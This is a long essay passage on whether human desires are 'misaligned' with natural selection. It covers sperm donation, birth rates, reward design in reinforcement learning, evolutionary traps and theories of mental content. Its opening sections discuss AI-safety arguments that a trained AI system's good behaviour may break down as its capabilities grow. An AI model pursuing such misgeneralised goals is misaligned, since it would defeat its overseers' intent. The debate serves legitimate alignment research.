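Parents' attachment to their children appears to depend less on genes than fitness would require. In 1994 a clinic in Cannes gave two mothers each other's daughters. DNA tests revealed the mistake when the girls were about ten, and both families kept the girl they had brought up. Adoptive parents raise children they know from the start are not genetically theirs. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) reports that men in Albuquerque invested more in the children of their current partner than in those of a former one, and interprets part of what men do for children as effort to keep the relationship with the mother.

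Sperm donation shows most clearly that most men don't pursue reproductive success itself. A donor's child counts as much towards his fitness as a child he raises, and donating takes only an afternoon. Dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have a thousand biological children, far more than anyone could have by dating. A man who wanted to maximise his fitness would pay clinics to take his sperm, but most men don't donate even though clinics pay donors.

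The desire for children can still be strong. Many parents would give up nearly everything else for their child, and people do care about grandchildren and the family line. But they usually want just a few children to love and bring up, and most are indifferent to descendants they will never meet.

### Whether eight billion people count as success

Writers on AI safety care about these facts because they compare natural selection to training and people to the trained system. In an essay quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that selection for inclusive fitness gave apes hunger and lust, and that when their descendants became intelligent enough to understand fitness, they invented condoms rather than start pursuing it. He expects that as an AI system's abilities grow, its good behaviour will fail in a similar way.

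Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), replies that Soares focuses on details and overlooks the outcome. Cannell estimates that humans have outdone a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. He thinks failure would mean that a species became intelligent, came to prefer other activities to breeding, and died out. If that were common, he says, we would expect to find traces of it, such as clever dinosaurs that abruptly went extinct, or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He also thinks people care about reproduction more directly than Soares allows, and points to the nobility's talk of bloodlines and the old command to be fruitful and multiply.

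The missing ruins are poor evidence, because we know of only one species that ever reached this stage. The numbers are a better argument, but they measure something other than what selection favours. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Cannell's opponent in the dialogue, describes a gene that lets its carriers have slightly more young than others, while each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every member of the species has it, even if the species shrinks to nothing. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it helped the species. Cannell answers that selection also acts between populations, and so removes genes that ruin the group. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this happens but thinks, as most biologists would, that it contributed very little to the design of human beings.

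They also disagree about whether it matters what an individual is trying to do. Cannell says it doesn't, since in many species most individuals never reproduce, and selection works through those failures. A man who chose not to have children has the same effect on selection as a boy who died at twelve. That is correct as a count of offspring, but it doesn't settle what individuals aim at. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a person who left no children could easily have left some by trying, and a great many could have. He grants that a few people do seem to aim at something like fitness, such as the most prolific sperm donors and Donald Cline, an American fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm on his patients.

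Steven Byrnes, who also commented on Cannell's essay, remarks that both sides are making a real comparison. People would be much further from maximizing fitness if nobody cared about their children, he says, and much closer if men spent their life savings on the chance to donate sperm.

The argument about the future is harder to settle. Benson-Tilsen thinks that human numbers grew as a side effect. People developed technology for their own purposes, and the power it gave them has so far led to more copies of human DNA. When people no longer need to reproduce to get what they want, he expects their fitness to be very low. Cannell calls this circular, because it uses a forecast of failure as evidence that evolution failed. Benson-Tilsen replies that people's stated intentions are evidence we already have. Those intentions are reasonable evidence of what people want today, but how people will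 act with far greater power is a prediction. He offers little support for it beyond his own hopes and those of people like him, some of whom want to leave DNA behind.

By the end of the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen had dropped the word "misaligned" because, he argued, evolution is not an agent and has no preferences about the long-run future for people to defy. He kept the claim that a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a planner that tries to achieve another, which he called "selection-misalignment".

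In 2022, Soares had already tried to separate three claims that people conflate here. The first is that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness but regularly trade it off against other things. He illustrates this with an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with cold reasoning that serves your genes better. Hardly anyone would accept the offer or decide by counting future grandchildren. He considers this claim uncontroversial and fully compatible with people loving their children. The second, stronger claim is that the future would not be very good if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. The third is that AI systems will not treat people kindly by default. The evidence from Albuquerque and Sweden supports the first claim about as well as evidence of this kind can. It gives no direct support to the other two, which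 depend on what a powerful system would do with goals that are only roughly right.

### Status as an aim that carried over

Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, asks whether selection made people pursue any abstract goal that stayed stable when the world changed, rather than whether they pursue fitness. He thinks status is such a goal. What earns prestige varies enormously between cultures, yet people everywhere learn to recognise it, and some plan for decades to become eminent surgeons or mathematicians, careers that did not exist in the Pleistocene.

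After much criticism, Tyre restated the point more narrowly. He had believed that selection could only attach desires to things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin, so it could not have made people want fitness itself. Male desire fits that view, since learning that an attractive woman is infertile does not make her less attractive. Status doesn't seem to fit it, because people work for a good reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. He no longer claims that evolution aligned humans, or that alignment is easy.

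Byrnes explains the drive for status without assuming an inborn concept of status. He thinks the brain rewards us when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about us. Faces and voices trigger this reward at first, and learning extends it to situations with a similar meaning, such as praise online. In his view, this mechanism works only for certain social matters and could not have produced a drive for inclusive fitness. If he is right that the reward is for feeling liked, flattering digital companions might satisfy the drive without giving a person any status.

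Other critics suspect that Tyre has defined status to fit what people already do. If "status" means whatever people in each culture compete for, people will always seem to pursue it accurately. One commenter notes that grooming marks rank in some primates, but that learning this did not make him want to be groomed. Dynomight tries to avoid the problem by considering only goals that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, and scores each out of ten for how strongly modern people still pursue it. Status gets 10, avoiding starvation and cold 9.5, finding a mate 8 and parenting 7. Dynomight admits to making the numbers up, but the order is plausible. If it is roughly right, people have kept most of the desires that selection gave them, but those desires together no longer promote fitness as they once did.

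### What the birth rate can and cannot test

These measures of success lead to different predictions about births. On Cannell's measure, people should stay numerous as they grow more powerful, and so far they have. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion around 2056. But this measure responds very slowly to low fertility. If fertility settled at 1.5 children per woman worldwide, below the 2.1 needed for replacement, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. It would still take about thirty generations, or nine hundred years, for 9 billion people to fall to 300,000, perhaps the number of chimpanzees in the wild, and for most of that time the measure would still rate humans as highly successful.

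The growth also doesn't support an argument that people want children. Since 1950 the population has more than tripled while births per woman have fallen by half, because far fewer children die. People's wish to keep their children alive therefore explains much of the current population of eight billion. The IFFS online atlas, which uses UN data, shows annual births peaking at 146.1 million in 2012 and falling to 132.1 million by 2023. The population is still growing for now because the large generations born earlier are of childbearing age.

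If people aimed at fitness, they should have had more surviving children as food, medicine and safety improved. Instead they had fewer births, and in the Swedish cohort the people with small families ended up with fewer descendants. This is the clearest failure of any of the predictions. Cannell responds that selection will correct the error, because people who want large families will leave more children, who may inherit or learn the same wish. If a tenth of the population had three children each and everyone else had 1.5, and all children copied their parents, the first group would be a majority after four generations.

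Real children copy their parents much less faithfully than that, and many leave the groups that encourage large families. Fertility shows no sign of recovering yet. Of the 236 countries that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined, 219 have a downward trend of their own, and none is levelling off. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) quotes the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who know of no society that set out to restore replacement-level fertility and then sustained it. A few decades of data cannot rule out a recovery that takes centuries, but such a recovery would happen because people had changed, which implies that people today are not aiming at fitness.

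Tyre's claim about status is compatible with low birth rates, because people who want status for its own sake should have fewer children wherever children get in the way of it. South Korea, which has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, seems to be such a place, since parents there spend heavily on private tuition to keep their children ahead of others. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (2024), Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum built an economic model of this competition and estimated that fertility would be 28% higher without it. That is a large effect for a single motive, although it comes from a model and would still leave Korea far below replacement. Careers and prestige alone also don't explain the worldwide pattern well, because Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that births have fallen mainly outside the rich countries, and among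 women with less money and schooling. They say that none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern, and offer only a conjecture of their own, that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

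## Why natural selection builds proxies, and when they fail

Once contraception was available, a single desire for descendants would have led to more children than separate desires for sex, status and a child or two to love. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have offered several reasons why selection seldom, if ever, produces such a desire. They have also used models to identify conditions in which it would do better than a set of narrower desires.

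### What an animal would need in order to want fitness

A monkey can easily learn from the reward of a fig's sweet taste because the taste comes with the first bite. If a mutation rewarded the monkey for raising its fitness instead, it would have to find out which of its acts had done so before it could learn from the reward. Eating a fig affects the number of grandchildren the monkey has, but that effect shows up only years later, when the monkey may be dead, and it is mixed with the effects of thousands of other meals.

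Counting offspring instead of grandchildren would shorten the wait, but would leave the monkey very little to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, point out that in a population of constant size, each couple has only two offspring on average. They imagine an animal with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. The animal tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more offspring, or picks at random after a tie. It settles on A, the better option, only two times in three.

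Animals born with a preference for A always choose it and average 5/3 offspring (about 1.67), while the experimenters average 14/9 (about 1.56). The ratio of the first type to the second therefore grows by about 7% a generation. After trying each option twenty times, the experimenters would choose wrongly less than 2% of the time, but no monkey has forty births to learn from. The inborn preference works because selection has in effect already tested the options on a great many ancestors.

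The individual still contributes knowledge of local conditions, such as which trees are in fruit this week. Robson and Robalino therefore compare evolution to the owner of a firm, who sets the incentives, and the individual to the manager, who uses what he knows to make the decisions. If conditions never changed, selection could fix the right behaviour directly, and the animal would not need desires.

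Another obstacle is that a gene can attach a reward only to something the brain already registers. The nerves that carry signals from sugar receptors develop in much the same way in every monkey, so a mutation can strengthen their effect on the brain's reward circuits. A monkey has no concept of fitness for a mutation to act on. People can learn one, but there is no reason to expect the learned concept to use the same cells in every brain, so it is hard to see how a mutation could reliably connect it to reward. This argument is strongest for inclusive fitness, which nobody understood before 1964, and weaker for the idea of having many descendants, which is simple and thousands of years old.

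Building in the necessary knowledge would be harder still. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) contrast this with building in a taste for carrots. Some animals like carrots a little more than others, and selection favours whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the link between eating carrots and leaving descendants. For a brain to know innately what vitamin A is, what it does in the body and how that affects reproduction, far more details would have to be right. They say that a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands and probably still guide us less well than taste does.

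An animal with all this knowledge would also need time and energy to use it. A rabbit that works out how a fox might affect its future litters starts running later than one that simply bolts. Samuelson and Swinkels note that the human brain uses an unusual amount of energy, that babies' large heads endanger mothers in childbirth, and that children take a long time to develop.

### Searching for the best reward

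Even an animal that could sense its fitness immediately might do better with some other reward. Evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The programmer usually supplies the reward, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward an evolutionary process would select.

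They start with a learner that has fixed abilities and limits, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function *F* that scores its whole life. For each candidate reward function *r*, they let the learner live in many of these environments, learning to obtain *r*, and then average its fitness. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average:

*r\** = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

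Here *h* is the history of a life spent learning from *r*, and E is the average over environments and chance events. There are two searches, one inside the other. The outer search represents natural selection and compares reward functions by the fitness they produce. The inner search is the learner's attempt to get reward, and *F* plays no part in it unless the reward is fitness. Since fitness is one of the candidate rewards, the best candidate produces at least as much fitness as rewarding fitness directly, and it might produce more.

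In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues reported a simulation in which the difference was very large. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can sense it only when standing on it. Eating the worm adds one to the bird's fitness and makes another worm appear at the end of one of the other two corridors.

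The bird learns a model of its world and always follows the plan that is best according to its model. But it plans as if only what it senses now matters, so it cannot take into account that it has just checked a corridor and found nothing. Singh and colleagues gave it various mixtures of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was zero if the bird had taken the same action in the same place one step earlier, and rose towards one the longer it had been since the bird last did so.

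When the bird was rewarded only for eating, which here is the same as fitness, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in its life. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best mixture of rewards, which weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147, the bird ate 408.7. The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model kept predicting food in places where it had found food before. The reward for novelty made the bird keep exploring the corridors despite those predictions.

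A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked would presumably have had much less use for novelty. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about another of their simulations. A simple reward for fitness would lead the learner to the best behaviour if it lived long enough, its world did not change, and its learning method was sure to find that behaviour eventually. But they add that fitness depends on the learner's whole life, so learning quickly usually matters more than finding the best behaviour eventually.

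The 2009 paper shows how a reward can develop for something that does not itself raise fitness. Food and water lie in different corners of a grid. Only food raises fitness, but a thirsty learner cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, however, the learner drank so much that it did not eat often enough.

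These worlds are tiny, and the researchers included novelty among the candidates because they expected it to help, so we can infer little about real birds from the size of the gap. But the comparison favored fitness in one way, because the simulated bird received its fitness as it ate each worm, which doesn't happen to any real animal.

### Desires that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. An animal must accept or reject an option, such as eating food that might be risky to get. It survives to breed with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It cannot observe these probabilities, but it has an estimate, *d*, of the difference *p* − *q*. The animal values surviving to breed at 1 and may also get a pleasure *y* from eating, so it eats whenever *y* + *d* is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels ask what value of *y* selection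 would favour.

In one of their examples, the true difference averages 1/6 + *d*/2 when the animal's estimate is *d*. An animal that cares only about success eats only if *d* is above zero. But when *d* is zero, eating improves its chances by 1/6 on average, and it still helps on average until *d* falls to −1/3. The animal therefore passes up many meals it should have eaten. A pleasure in eating worth 1/3 corrects this, because it makes the animal indifferent exactly where the true difference averages zero.

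If the animal's estimates were right, the best value of *y* would be zero. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that an animal that fully understood causes and probabilities would do strictly better if it wanted only as many descendants as possible than if it also wanted food or sex for their own sake. Desires for such intermediate things help only because animals misjudge what those things lead to.

The strength of a desire should therefore reflect how badly the animal would misjudge an action without it. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. When an animal's own judgement is nearly worthless, the urge should be close to irresistible. Samuelson and Swinkels give as examples blinking, which people can hold off for only a few seconds, and coughing after swallowing water the wrong way.

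They also use the model to explain why people who struggle to resist cashews on the table can easily leave them in the pantry. A hunter's opinion that today is a bad day for hunting may be well informed, because he can observe the weather and the tracks. His opinion that he can safely refuse a steak in front of him is less reliable, since many years of plenty are poor evidence that no famine is coming. Selection should then favour a moderate liking for steak, together with discomfort at leaving steak that is within reach. The discomfort pushes him to eat what is there without sending him on dangerous hunts.

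The model depends on the animal using a single rule to turn evidence into estimates, even though some evidence is better than the rest. Real animals are more flexible, but they can hardly have a separate, well-tuned rule for every situation. Every animal in the model also already values success as well as food, which is a more important limitation for the question of aims. The model therefore explains why selection would add appetites to a desire for fitness, but not why that desire is missing. We need the earlier arguments about late feedback, few offspring and absent concepts to explain that.

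### Feelings that depend on comparison

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, used a related approach to explain why people judge their success by comparison with their own past and with their neighbours. A 2005 draft of the paper describes a forager who chooses between plans for finding fruit. More fruit makes her happier, and she picks the plan with the highest expected happiness. But her brain can produce only so much happiness or misery, and she cannot tell two plans apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

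Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she cannot feel differences below 0.05. If the scale evenly covers harvests from 0 to 1,000 fruits, plans that bring 40 and 50 fruits differ by only 0.01, and she might choose either. If it covers only harvests from 30 to 60, the same plans differ by about 0.33, and the better one is obvious. But a narrow scale has to move when conditions change. In Rayo and Becker's solution, the scale shrinks to a single step, close to the harvest she could expect from the best plan. Her past harvests and her neighbours' both help to show what that harvest is, so both affect how pleased she feels.

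Without the limit on perception, any scale on which more fruit feels better would lead to the same choices, and without the limit on happiness, a steep enough scale would make even small differences noticeable. The model assumes that happiness depends on things like fruit, health and sex, so it explains why people get used to good fortune but not why they want fruit rather than descendants. Robson and Samuelson (2011) discuss the further complication that the value people place on an outcome when choosing it can differ from how it feels when it comes.

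### A forager before and after a change

Suppose half the fruits in a forest are sweet and the rest are bland. Half of all the fruits are rich, with 60 kcal each, and the others have 20 kcal. Nine in ten sweet fruits are rich, but only one in ten bland fruits are, so the correlation between sweetness and richness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A sweet fruit contains 56 kcal on average and a bland one 24. Selection should therefore produce foragers that will spend up to 32 kcal to get a sweet fruit instead of a bland one.

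One of these foragers has a bland fruit in front of it and sees a sweet one that it would burn 20 kcal to reach. It makes the trip, for an average net gain of 12 kcal. Then other plants spread through the forest, until only 55% of sweet fruits are rich and 45% of bland ones are. The correlation between sweetness and richness is now 0.1, and sweetness is worth 4 kcal. The forager still values sweetness at 32 kcal, so it makes the same trip and loses an average of 16 kcal.

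Compare a forager that wants energy rather than sweetness and can work out which fruits are rich, at a cost of 5 kcal per decision. It makes the trip only if the distant fruit is rich and the near one is poor, which gains it 20 kcal. Before the change, that was true 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so it gained 16.2 − 5 = 11.2 kcal on average, slightly less than the forager that just liked sweetness. After the change it is true only 30% of the time, and the forager gains about 1 kcal, but its rival is losing 16. The more direct aim would also have won from the start if working out the answer had cost 4 kcal instead of 5. (Energy is itself only a proxy for fitness, though a closer one than sweetness.)

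A forager can recover from such a change by learning, as mice do when they come to prefer a food that has nourished them. Selection can also correct the desire over many generations. Trips vary in length, so a forager that valued sweetness at 30 kcal would skip a few of the most wasteful trips and do slightly better than one that valued it at 32 kcal.

### Striped rods, giant eggs and beer bottles

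A proxy can also mislead an animal when an object has more of the attractive feature than the real thing. Researchers call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot near the tip of a parent's yellow bill. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a range of models, and a thin red rod with three white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent later placed pairs of dummy eggs on the rim of adult herring gulls' nests. The gulls tended to roll in the larger egg first, even when it was bigger than any egg a gull could lay.

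Selection could shape these responses only through the bills and eggs that gulls encountered. Chicks did not encounter striped rods in the wild, so none starved from preferring one to its mother. Among real eggs, a preference for bigger ones works about as well as a preference for those closest to seven centimetres long, and may need simpler wiring. A gull that prefers giant eggs is therefore working normally, and the preference is harmless until someone puts a giant egg beside the nest.

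People did something like that by accident in Western Australia, by discarding beer bottles. *Beetles on the bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles trying to mate with them. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base, so they resembled the wing cases of a very large female. When Gwynne and Rentz put out four bottles, beetles found two of them within half an hour. The males stayed until someone removed them. One stayed on its bottle while ants bit at its genitals, and a dead male covered in ants lay nearby. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted no beetles.

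A beetle that wanted offspring, or even a female, would eventually have had reason to give up. These males seem to have had no way to detect that their attempts to mate with the bottles were failing. The report is a short field note, and we can't tell from it how many males the bottles occupied or whether fewer females found mates as a result.

### Evolutionary traps, and getting out of them

Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a changed environment makes a once useful preference harmful. In *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih (2013) explain that an option can become more attractive without becoming any better, as with the bottles. It can also become worse while looking the same, as when farmers mow a meadow where birds are nesting. Traps are most harmful when an option becomes both more attractive and worse.

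Mayflies are a clear case because researchers know which cue misleads them. Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies also swarmed over dry asphalt roads and laid eggs on them, where the eggs died. Solar panels polarise light even more strongly than water does. When Horváth and colleagues (2010) divided panels with white strips, far fewer insects came, although the strips did not change how suitable the panels were for eggs.

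A trap can be worse for a population than ordinary bad habitat. Animals use habitat they recognise as poor only when better places are full, so a shrinking population retreats to the good places. But animals choose a trap first, so as falling numbers leave more room in it, a larger share of the survivors may end up there.

Some populations have nevertheless evolved out of a trap. People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935, and the toads' poison kills many of the native predators that try to eat them. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine (2006) compared red-bellied black snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them and more resistant to the poison. Experience did not seem to explain these differences. Phillips and Shine could not teach snakes that had never encountered toads to avoid poisonous prey, and repeated small doses of poison did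 not make snakes more resistant. If the differences are inherited, they arose in fewer than 23 generations.

Moths in brightly lit towns may have changed in a similar way. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert (2016) collected ermine moth caterpillars from town and country sites around Basel and raised them under the same conditions. As adults, the moths from lit places were less likely to fly to a lamp. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest in passing that moths have a taste for flying towards light, presumably because it brings them into contact with other moths. High-speed filming by Samuel Fabian, Yash Sondhi and colleagues (2024) suggests a different proxy. They found that flying insects tilt their backs towards a lamp, as if the brightest direction were up. Tilting towards the brightest direction keeps an insect level under the night sky but sends it in circles near a lamp.

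Selection can correct a preference only if individuals already have heritable differences and enough of them survive while the preference evolves. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) followed a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in Nevada. Cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain on which the caterpillars survived better than on their native food plant, and over several decades the butterflies evolved to lay their eggs only on the plantain. The ranchers removed their cattle in 2005, and the grass grew up and shaded the plantain. The population died out within a few years, before its preference could evolve back. Butterflies that used the native plant later recolonised the meadow.

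In each of these cases, selection adjusted the old proxy or added another. No population escaped by coming to want something closer to fitness. The black snakes, for example, seem to have acquired an aversion to toads, which would not protect them from the next poisonous animal that people introduce.

### A general theory of proxy failure, and its critics

When schools judge teachers by test results, teachers may begin to teach to the test, and the results then become a worse guide to what pupils know. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that many failures in economics, machine learning and ecology have the same cause. They say that basing rewards or selection on an imperfect measure of a goal creates pressure that tends to make the measure worse, though the failure is often only partial.

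The forest example didn't explain why the link between sweetness and energy weakened, but their theory gives a reason to expect it. If foragers spread the seeds of whatever tastes sweet, a plant that can make its fruit sweet with little sugar saves energy and still gets its seeds spread. A West African climbing shrub may be one such plant. It makes brazzein, a protein that is hundreds of times sweeter than sugar but provides almost no energy in the amounts a fruit contains. Elaine Guevara and colleagues (2016) found that gorillas have mutations in a taste receptor that may stop them from tasting brazzein as sweet. They suggest that the plant evolved to attract seed-carriers without giving them much energy, and that gorillas evolved a defence. This is a plausible interpretation of the genetic evidence, but nobody has observed the process directly.

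Nursery web spiders show how a proxy can fail only partly. The male courts with a gift wrapped in silk, usually an insect, but some males wrap a plant scrap or an empty husk instead. In a 2011 study that John and colleagues cite, Maria Albo and colleagues found that females accepted worthless gifts about as often as real ones but ended the mating sooner when the gift was worthless, so the cheating males transferred less sperm. The wrapped parcel remains a usable sign of food because females also check what is inside.

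The theory fits cases like these, in which somebody gains by raising the measure without serving the goal. It explains much less about the jewel beetles or the mayflies, because nobody gained when beetles were attracted to beer bottles or mayflies laid eggs on asphalt. Those proxies failed because people changed the insects' surroundings for unrelated reasons.

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), one of twenty commentaries the journal printed with the article, argues that a varied and changing pool of agents limits the damage. The toad example offers some support for this. If every black snake had been equally keen on toads and equally sensitive to their poison, selection could not have changed either trait.

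Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, objects to John and colleagues' claim that the brain's goal is the organism's "fitness, utility, or wellbeing", because these can diverge. Natural selection is slow, so within a lifetime an animal's goals can be based only on what it finds rewarding, and the connection between reward and fitness is "purely historic". He thinks selection may be correcting the attraction of drugs over generations, and mentions a gene that makes alcohol less appealing in some populations.

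If the goal is not fitness, it is harder to say why an addiction is a failure, since drugs act on the same reward system as everything else people want. Ainslie proposes that an addictive reward produces only a temporary preference, whereas a real goal outlasts such preferences. By this test, a smoker who keeps buying cigarettes and regretting it is following a failed proxy, but a couple who use contraception all their lives and never regret it are not, however few descendants they leave.

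## What a drive is about, and whether natural selection has a target

A squirrel burying its first nut probably wants to hide the nut, and shows no sign of wanting to survive the winter. A sceptic might say that we choose between these descriptions ourselves, because nothing in the squirrel's brain explicitly specifies an aim. On this view, "it wants to hide nuts" may be more cautious than "it wants to survive", but neither states a fact.

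Philosophers call what a mental state is about its content, and they disagree about what determines it. A theory of content has to allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why the simplest theory, that a state is about whatever causes it, doesn't. If you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, the theory implies that your brain state is about paper as well as cats, so you haven't made a mistake. We also need to allow for mistakes in drives if we want to ask whether a squirrel that buries a Christmas ornament has got what it wanted.

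### Content from evolved function

Teleosemantics is the view that what a mental state is about depends on its evolved function, or on the functions of the systems that produce and use it. On the usual account, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that made selection favour them. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals leave descendants. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, so it counts as failing to perform it. A brain state can similarly fail by occurring when the condition it is supposed to match is absent.

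Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, and looking up helps them only if an eagle is there. He therefore takes the call to be about eagles, and would do so even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. A needless glance does a monkey little harm, while ignoring a real eagle could kill it, so selection can favour a signal that is usually wrong. He thinks the same holds when one part of a brain produces a signal and another part acts on it.

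The standard test case is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, such things are mostly insects. If an experimenter rolls a small black pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, has the frog made a mistake?

Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first versions of teleosemantics, would say that the frog was wrong about the pellet. She looks at the system that uses the signal, here the one that catches prey, and asks what had to be true on the past occasions when using the signal helped frogs. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. Selection can favour a system only for responses it makes, and a frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but cannot detect nutrients. On her view the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog was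 right about the pellet. A frog can still be wrong in her sense, for example when damage to its thalamus, a brain area, leads it to attack an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

These theories also give different accounts of the beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles. On Millikan's approach, a male on a bottle has mistaken it for a female, while on Neander's, his visual system has correctly registered something shiny, brown and bumpy. So whether we call such an animal deceived or successful at reaching a proxy depends partly on which theory of content we accept.

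Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show what is wrong with Millikan's answer. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. They start climbing the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state is about the absence of snorf, not about red. Pietroski objected that if you planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. Some may never have seen a snorf and would not recognise one. Millikan later accepted that her theory has this consequence, and argued that what causes a representation need not be what it represents.

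Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than enjoying a view. But people often climb hills for the view, and if the kimu wanted to avoid snorf, their behaviour around the flag would be very hard to understand. The kimu resemble the isolated squirrels, whose urge to bury nuts also had a benefit they knew nothing about. Neander's approach better predicts what animals like these will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also fits mainstream research on vision better, because vision researchers assume that the brain represents visible features before anything hidden behind them. Millikan's approach does better with thoughts about properties that no sense can detect, such as whether a plant is nutritious. Neander's theory covers only perception and would have to be extended to include these thoughts.

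### What hunger is about

Neander's theory is easier to apply to the taste of sugar than to hunger. On her theory, a sweet taste presumably means sugar, while on Millikan's it means something closer to usable energy. A mouse that licks sucralose is then mistaken according to both theories. If it licked a real sugar that its body could not burn, it would be mistaken only according to Millikan's.

Papineau first proposed that a desire is for the effect that made selection favour it. On this account, hunger is a desire for food because it led our ancestors to eat. But eating also gave them energy, kept them alive and helped them to raise children, and selection favoured hunger because of all these effects. Taken literally, the account might make hunger a desire for grandchildren. It has the same difficulty with people who want sex but don't want babies.

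In his 2016 chapter, Papineau deals with this by defining a desire's function more narrowly. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen around the body, which keeps the animal alive. If the lungs fail, no oxygen circulates, but the heart is still doing its job. Thirst has done its job once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach then prevents the water from doing any good. He concludes that desires aim at immediate results such as water, sex or esteem, and not at survival or reproduction.

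By the same reasoning, the squirrel's urge to bury a nut has fulfilled its function once the nut is underground. If a neighbour steals the nut, the squirrel may starve, but the urge was not faulty.

This gives a principled reason to say that a drive is about something more immediate than survival, but it is less clear how immediate. The immediate result of hunger could be food in the stomach, food in the mouth or just chewing. Papineau's rule is to take the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to have when we treat it as a single unit. Researchers who divide the feeding system into different units could then disagree about what hunger is for.

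A devaluation test can help here because it examines what controls an animal's behaviour now. Two rats may have the same ancestors and the same inherited hunger, yet one presses a lever from habit and the other presses it for the pellet. The test can distinguish them, although their evolutionary history cannot. An experimenter can also devalue part of an outcome. Suppose a rat presses one lever for chocolate pellets and another for banana pellets with the same calories, and then eats its fill of chocolate. If it then presses less for chocolate but not for banana, it was seeking something more specific than energy.

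Millikan could accept any such result and still say that hunger is about food, because she uses history to decide what counts as success. The test doesn't refute her, but it does limit how well we can use her answer to predict what a rat will do next. When a desire is learned, its history is easier to connect to what controls behavior now. Fred Dretske, another founder of teleosemantics, argued that a brain state can acquire a function through an individual's own learning. If a rat presses a lever because sugar used to follow, the relevant history took place in the laboratory, and the experimenter has a record of it.

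### What a drive is for and what an animal wants

A drive's function is different from its content, or what it is about, and people often say that animals want to survive because they confuse the two. The heart's function includes keeping the animal alive, but a heart isn't about anything. Hunger has that function too, but it doesn't follow that a hungry mouse is thinking about survival or wants it.

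A behaviour can have useful effects that are not the animal's reasons for doing it. Burying a nut leads to a later meal, which helps a squirrel survive and perhaps reproduce, and selection favoured burying because of these effects. But the squirrel wants to bury the nut as a means to a meal only if it somehow connects the two. Someone who wants a thing only as a means loses interest when it stops serving the end, as a driver stops buying petrol after selling the car. If an animal wants something that serves none of its other aims, it wants that thing for its own sake, however useful the thing may be.

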